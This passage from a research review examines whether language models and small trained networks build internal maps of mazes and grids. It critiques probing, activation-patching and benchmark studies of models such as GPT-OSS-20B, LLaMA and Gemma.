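Legal moves and the compass come first, while a precise position and the streets take much longer. The researchers conclude that the network first groups intersections by their legal moves and only later tells apart the intersections within each group. The last row fits this account, because the grouping is tightest early and then loosens. The network starts to drive well when the precise position appears, long after the legal moves do.

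Differences between the two tests may explain part of this order. The legal-move test averages over many visits, which removes most of the noise, while the position test has to succeed on individual visits. After 1,500 updates, the averages give the right legal moves for 86.8% of intersections, yet 96.7% of stress rides still contain an illegal turn. The network evidently cannot use the information in these averages on an actual ride. The results come from a single training run.

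The same run shows that a single behavioural score can mislead. After 200 updates, the network scored 0.404 for compression, not far below its final 0.484, although 1.8% of its stress rides stayed on real streets. The network can continue two routes to the same intersection in the same way because it makes the same mistakes after both.

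## Testing general language models on grids and mazes

The maze and taxi networks each learned a single task, whereas a general language model learns from ordinary text and is given a maze only in its prompt. It may therefore lack a separate feature for each connection, which Terry has. It can also write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers have decoded grids from such models and tried a few interventions, but nobody appears to have edited a single stored connection and had the model produce the correct route for the edited maze.

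### A rough map in GPT-OSS-20B

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The prompt shows the whole grid as characters, one token per cell, and the model chooses one move at a time. The grids range from 7×7 to 15×15 and from empty rooms to mazes without loops. The model chose an optimal move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7% on the largest, and 66.6% in the mazes without loops.

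To decode the grid, the researchers took activations from the last tokens of the prompt, before the model started to reason. They added the coordinates of one cell and trained a probe to predict whether that cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Applying the probe to every cell produces a map. On 11×11 grids, the size on which it did best, a two-layer probe was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers conclude that the model stores the grid in a non-linear form.

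The linear probe would have failed however the model stored the grid. The coordinates appear to enter as two plain numbers, so for any one grid, the score for each kind of cell changes linearly with position. The probe can therefore predict each kind only within a single convex region, which rules out even an outer wall around an open room. Training a separate linear probe for each position, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues did for jirpy, would be a fairer test.

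The two-layer probe's accuracy of 75.7% is also hard to judge, because the study doesn't compare it with a fixed guess. In the study's sample grids, the outer ring is always wall. Guessing "wall" for every cell on the ring and "open" for every cell inside would be correct for 119 of the 121 cells in an empty 11×11 grid, or 98%. In a maze of the usual design, with a room at every second cell, the same guess would be correct for about 87 cells, or 72%. If the study's accuracy counts all cells equally, the probe's score is therefore weak evidence of a map. The score is low partly because the researchers balanced the classes in training, which leads the probe to label several cells near the agent as "agent" and several near the goal as "goal".

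The positions of the agent and the goal are better evidence. Even on 15×15 grids, the cell that the probe rated most likely was on average less than two steps from the true one. If positions are spread evenly over the inner cells, always guessing the centre would be off by about 6.5 steps on average. The activations contain rough positions for the agent and the goal, but the probe recovers walls less well. This information is enough to give the general direction of the goal, like the goal compass in the taxi networks, but not to find a way through a maze.

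After the model had reasoned, the map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. Another probe predicted the model's next moves, and its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the activations from the layout towards the next action. But the model has usually chosen a move in its reasoning by this point, and the move probe still gets about a third of first moves wrong. It may be reading the wrong tokens or layers, and so may the map probe.

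Arghal and colleagues also compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. This could mean the model acts on a faulty map, but some matches will occur by chance, since two of the four moves are usually good in an open room when the goal is diagonal from the current position. Conversely, of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the real grid when it was 7×7, and 61.1% when it was 15×15.

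The researchers then tried activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They used pairs of 7×7 grids that had the agent or the goal in different places and no best move in common. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 runs. Copying all layers did change it, but this is weak evidence about whether the model stores a map. At the last token before the answer, the copied activations determine the answer, so the patch has to work. At the grid tokens, copying every layer is much like giving the model the other grid as input. No intervention in the study therefore links the decoded map to the moves.

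### Six descriptions of the same grid

If a model has a general map of space, it should build the same map from different descriptions. *From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) tested this with Meta's LLaMA models on a 5×5 grid without obstacles. It described the grid in six ways: two used coordinates (in the data format JSON or in chess notation), two used drawings (with symbols or words) and two used prose (by row or by column). The format mattered a great deal for mid-sized models. LLaMA-3.1-8B reached the goal in 66% of trials with JSON coordinates, but in at most 30% with any drawing or prose description.

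Martorell averaged this model's activations over all tokens of the prompt and used linear regression to predict 50 yes-or-no values: whether each cell held the agent and whether it held the goal. Every regression fit its training data perfectly (R² = 1.0), as it would have for any set of values, because it had 4,096 inputs and fewer than 500 examples. The useful scores are therefore those on the 10% of examples held out from training.

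On held-out examples, the regressions for every layer and format beat versions trained on shuffled targets. This is weak evidence, because the shuffled versions had strongly negative R² values, while always predicting the average scores about 0. The held-out scores may also be too high. Each trial contributed several examples with the same goal, and the prompt for each step included the earlier steps. Martorell does not say whether the split kept all examples from a trial together. If it did not, the regression could predict a test example's goal from its similarity to training examples from the same trial.

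Regressions trained on one format mostly failed on the others, though they did less badly on formats in the same class. No single unit (one number in a layer's activations) tracked the same cell in all six formats. However, 448 units were correlated with the agent's horizontal position in every format, and 258 with its vertical position. The model may therefore have some information about coordinates that holds across formats, and much more that depends on the wording.

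Martorell also found 286 units that were correlated, in all six formats, with whether the chosen move was correct, compared with 12 in a shuffled control. The model's success rate was 55% with these units set to zero and 59% without the change, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 trials each. Martorell then silenced every unit correlated with correct moves in the JSON format, but these made up 59.7% of all units, and the model stopped producing coherent answers. Neither edit shows whether the model uses its information about the grid, because the first was too narrow to have a clear effect and the second caused general damage.

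### From format sensitivity to "no world model"

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (April 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a similar pattern of behaviour. It gave four language models the same mazes, 50 of each size, both as adjacency lists and as drawings made of characters. The table shows how many the models solved when told to reason step by step.

| Model | 5×5 list | 5×5 drawing | 7×7 list | 7×7 drawing | 9×9 list | 9×9 drawing |
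|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 86% | 34% | 80% | 16% | 42% | 14% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 78% | 26% | 60% | 8% | 24% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74% | 30% | 40% | 14% | 24% | 10% |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 32% | 24% | 16% | 8% | 12% |

For mazes up to 7×7, the paper summarises Gemini's results as 80–86% with lists and 16–34% with drawings. On 6×6 lists, this prompt gave 78%, and a prompt that asked for an explanation after the answer gave 84%. The paper argues that a robust world model would work in any format, and concludes that the models rely on rules of thumb tied to one format.

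The results count against a single map that the models build equally well from any description, but they do not rule out a map built from adjacency lists. The paper acknowledges that its evidence is behavioural and that the models may encode spatial structure without using it consistently. A drop in accuracy may come from reading the drawing, building the map, planning the route or writing the answer. Stan and Terry can read only one format and would fail on every drawing, yet editing their stored connections can change their routes. Beckmann and colleagues likewise found an accurate street map inside the Manhattan network trained on random walks, even though some of its long rides contained illegal turns.

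The two formats may not pose the same task. In the adjacency-list mazes, walls lie between cells. The paper's sample drawing gives each cell one character, open or wall, so it cannot show a wall between two open cells. If the test drawings follow the sample, they show different mazes from the lists. If they use extra characters for the walls, a 5×5 maze needs at least 9×9 characters, and the model has to convert positions in the drawing back to cell coordinates. Either problem would help explain why all four models score similarly on drawings, from 26% to 34% on 5×5 mazes and from 10% to 14% on 9×9 mazes, although their scores on lists differ widely.

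The scoring can also mark a correct answer wrong, because an answer must match the reference route exactly and these mazes contain loops, so some have several shortest routes. Exact matching also counts near misses as failures. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), a specialised solver gave 33 wrong answers in 6,000 attempts at hard mazes, but 31 of them were complete routes from start to goal that were longer than necessary, 22 by only two steps. Exact matching probably does not explain Gemini's gap, though, because the same rule applied to the lists, where Gemini matched the reference route in 43 of 50 small mazes. The 52-point gap is also far too large to be due to chance, even with only 50 mazes, although smaller differences in the table could be.

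Some scores suggest that models had trouble following the instructions rather than reasoning about space. When not asked to reason, Claude-Haiku-4.5 solved none of the 5×5 mazes given as lists but 28% of the 6×6 ones. Both figures stayed the same when the prompt included three or five solved examples.

Each model was also asked four questions about distances in one maze, the last of which repeated the first. Claude-Haiku-4.5 often referred back to its earlier analysis, while Gemini usually repeated its search. The paper counts Gemini's repetition as a failure to build up spatial knowledge. Repeating a search is inefficient, but it is a reasonable way to avoid relying on an earlier mistake.

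### Results from newer models

Stronger models have since done much better on mazes given as images. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 96% of such mazes, GPT-5.4 solved 91% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 4%, and its successor, Opus 4.7, about 30%. Low scores on image mazes are therefore not a general limit of language models. However, GPT-5.5 solved only 15% with reasoning switched off, compared with 92% at its low reasoning setting, so much of the search probably takes place in the reasoning text. According to the paper's subtitle, high accuracy does not imply visual planning.

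Mazes that a model has to explore are harder. In *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026), the model learns about the maze from the results of its moves. Four lighter models did no better than a random walk on mazes of 5×4 cells and larger. In a few runs on one set of mazes, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 30% of the time, with twice the usual number of steps, and Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-5.1 had similar trouble when Arghal and colleagues hid distant cells from it. It backtracked needlessly and moved towards dead ends it had already seen. These tasks require a model to keep a map over many turns, but poor planning could cause the same failures.

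### Layouts that form in the prompt

A language model may also form a map and then fail to use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) built on earlier work by Park and colleagues. They assigned unrelated words to the cells of a 4×4 or 5×5 grid, then gave models the sequence of words from a long random walk through the grid. They also tested words arranged in a line. The models had never seen these arrangements, so they had to work out the layout from the prompt.

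The researchers used two measures of how well the activations reflect the grid's layout. The first is the correlation between distances in the activations and distances on the grid. The second, normalised *Dirichlet energy*, is the sum of the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words, divided by the same sum for all pairs. It is low when neighbours have similar activations. For example, suppose words A, B and C stand in a line and each has a single number as its activation. If the values are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4) = 2/6. If they are 0, 2 and 1, it is (4 + 1)/(4 + 1 + 1) = 5/6.

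As the walk grew longer, the activations of four open models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo-2-13B) generally came to match the layout. The models could then name a valid next word when they continued the walk. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, although their activations matched the layout just as well.

In a second task, the prompt followed the walk with examples of a rule such as "two cells down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy on 4×4 grids was about 40%. For the rule "one cell down", a model could score 33% by picking any word that had appeared next to the given one. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

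Lepori and colleagues call the layouts largely *inert*, meaning that researchers can decode them but the models do not use them for the task. They did not edit any activations, so they based this conclusion on the models' behaviour and on the activations at different tokens. The layout decoded from the activations for the example words was less accurate than the one decoded from those for the walk. The models may therefore fail to carry the layout forward to where they need it, rather than have it there and ignore it.

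The layout may also be partly a by-product of attention, which mixes information from nearby words. Words that are neighbours on the grid often appear close together in a random walk, so their activations could become similar even if no later layer used the similarity. A model also does not need a map to continue the walk, since it can copy a word that followed the current one earlier.

Models that write out their reasoning did better on lines, but the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models tested were almost perfect when given explicit coordinates. Newer models may no longer have this problem with grids.

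*Context Is King* (2026) provides opposing evidence. Its prompts put the days of the week in a new order, and a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters answered questions about that order. When the researchers replaced the activation for the day in the question with the activation for another day, the answer changed to fit the other day's place in the new order. The model therefore uses an order it learned from the prompt. But the edit changes only which day the question is about, so it does not identify where the model stores the order.

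### What a causal test would require

A convincing test would start with mazes that a language model can solve without writing out its reasoning. A researcher could then repeat the spiral-maze edit described earlier, with edits to unrelated connections as a control, and check whether the model's first step fits the original maze or the edited one. The edit should also change the model's answer about the distance from a to b, which would show that the model can use the same stored maze for more than one task.

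*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) uses a similar scoring method. The researchers copied activations between pairs of board positions in a language model that plays a game with X and O, and recorded which position's best move the model made. Without copying, the model made the other position's best move in 10 of 100 pairs, so edits have to beat that rate to count as successful. The researchers could also decode whose turn it was, but adding the direction for the other player's turn did not control the move.

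Backup copies are a bigger problem in large models, which can spread them over dozens of layers. The place to edit may also differ between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used patching to find where models store a planned rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching worked at the last word of the first line until around layer 30, and at the line break after that. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching worked at the last word but had no effect at the line break.

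If a model writes in its reasoning that (0,0) connects to (0,1), this gives it another copy of the connection to use later, even if a researcher has removed the connection from the activations for the prompt. The edit would therefore have to stay in place while the model writes its reasoning. Researchers could also change the written sentence, but that would test whether the model uses its notes. Potapov (2026) similarly argues in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* that a map kept in notes or in a program does not establish that the model has a corresponding internal state.

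Nobody has a complete list of the states that affect a general language model's behaviour. The maze generator records every connection, but the model also responds to associations from its training. Arghal and colleagues placed a useless key in grids that had no door. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. A list of walls, positions and goals would not predict this. An edit meant to move a wall could likewise change behaviours that researchers did not think to test.
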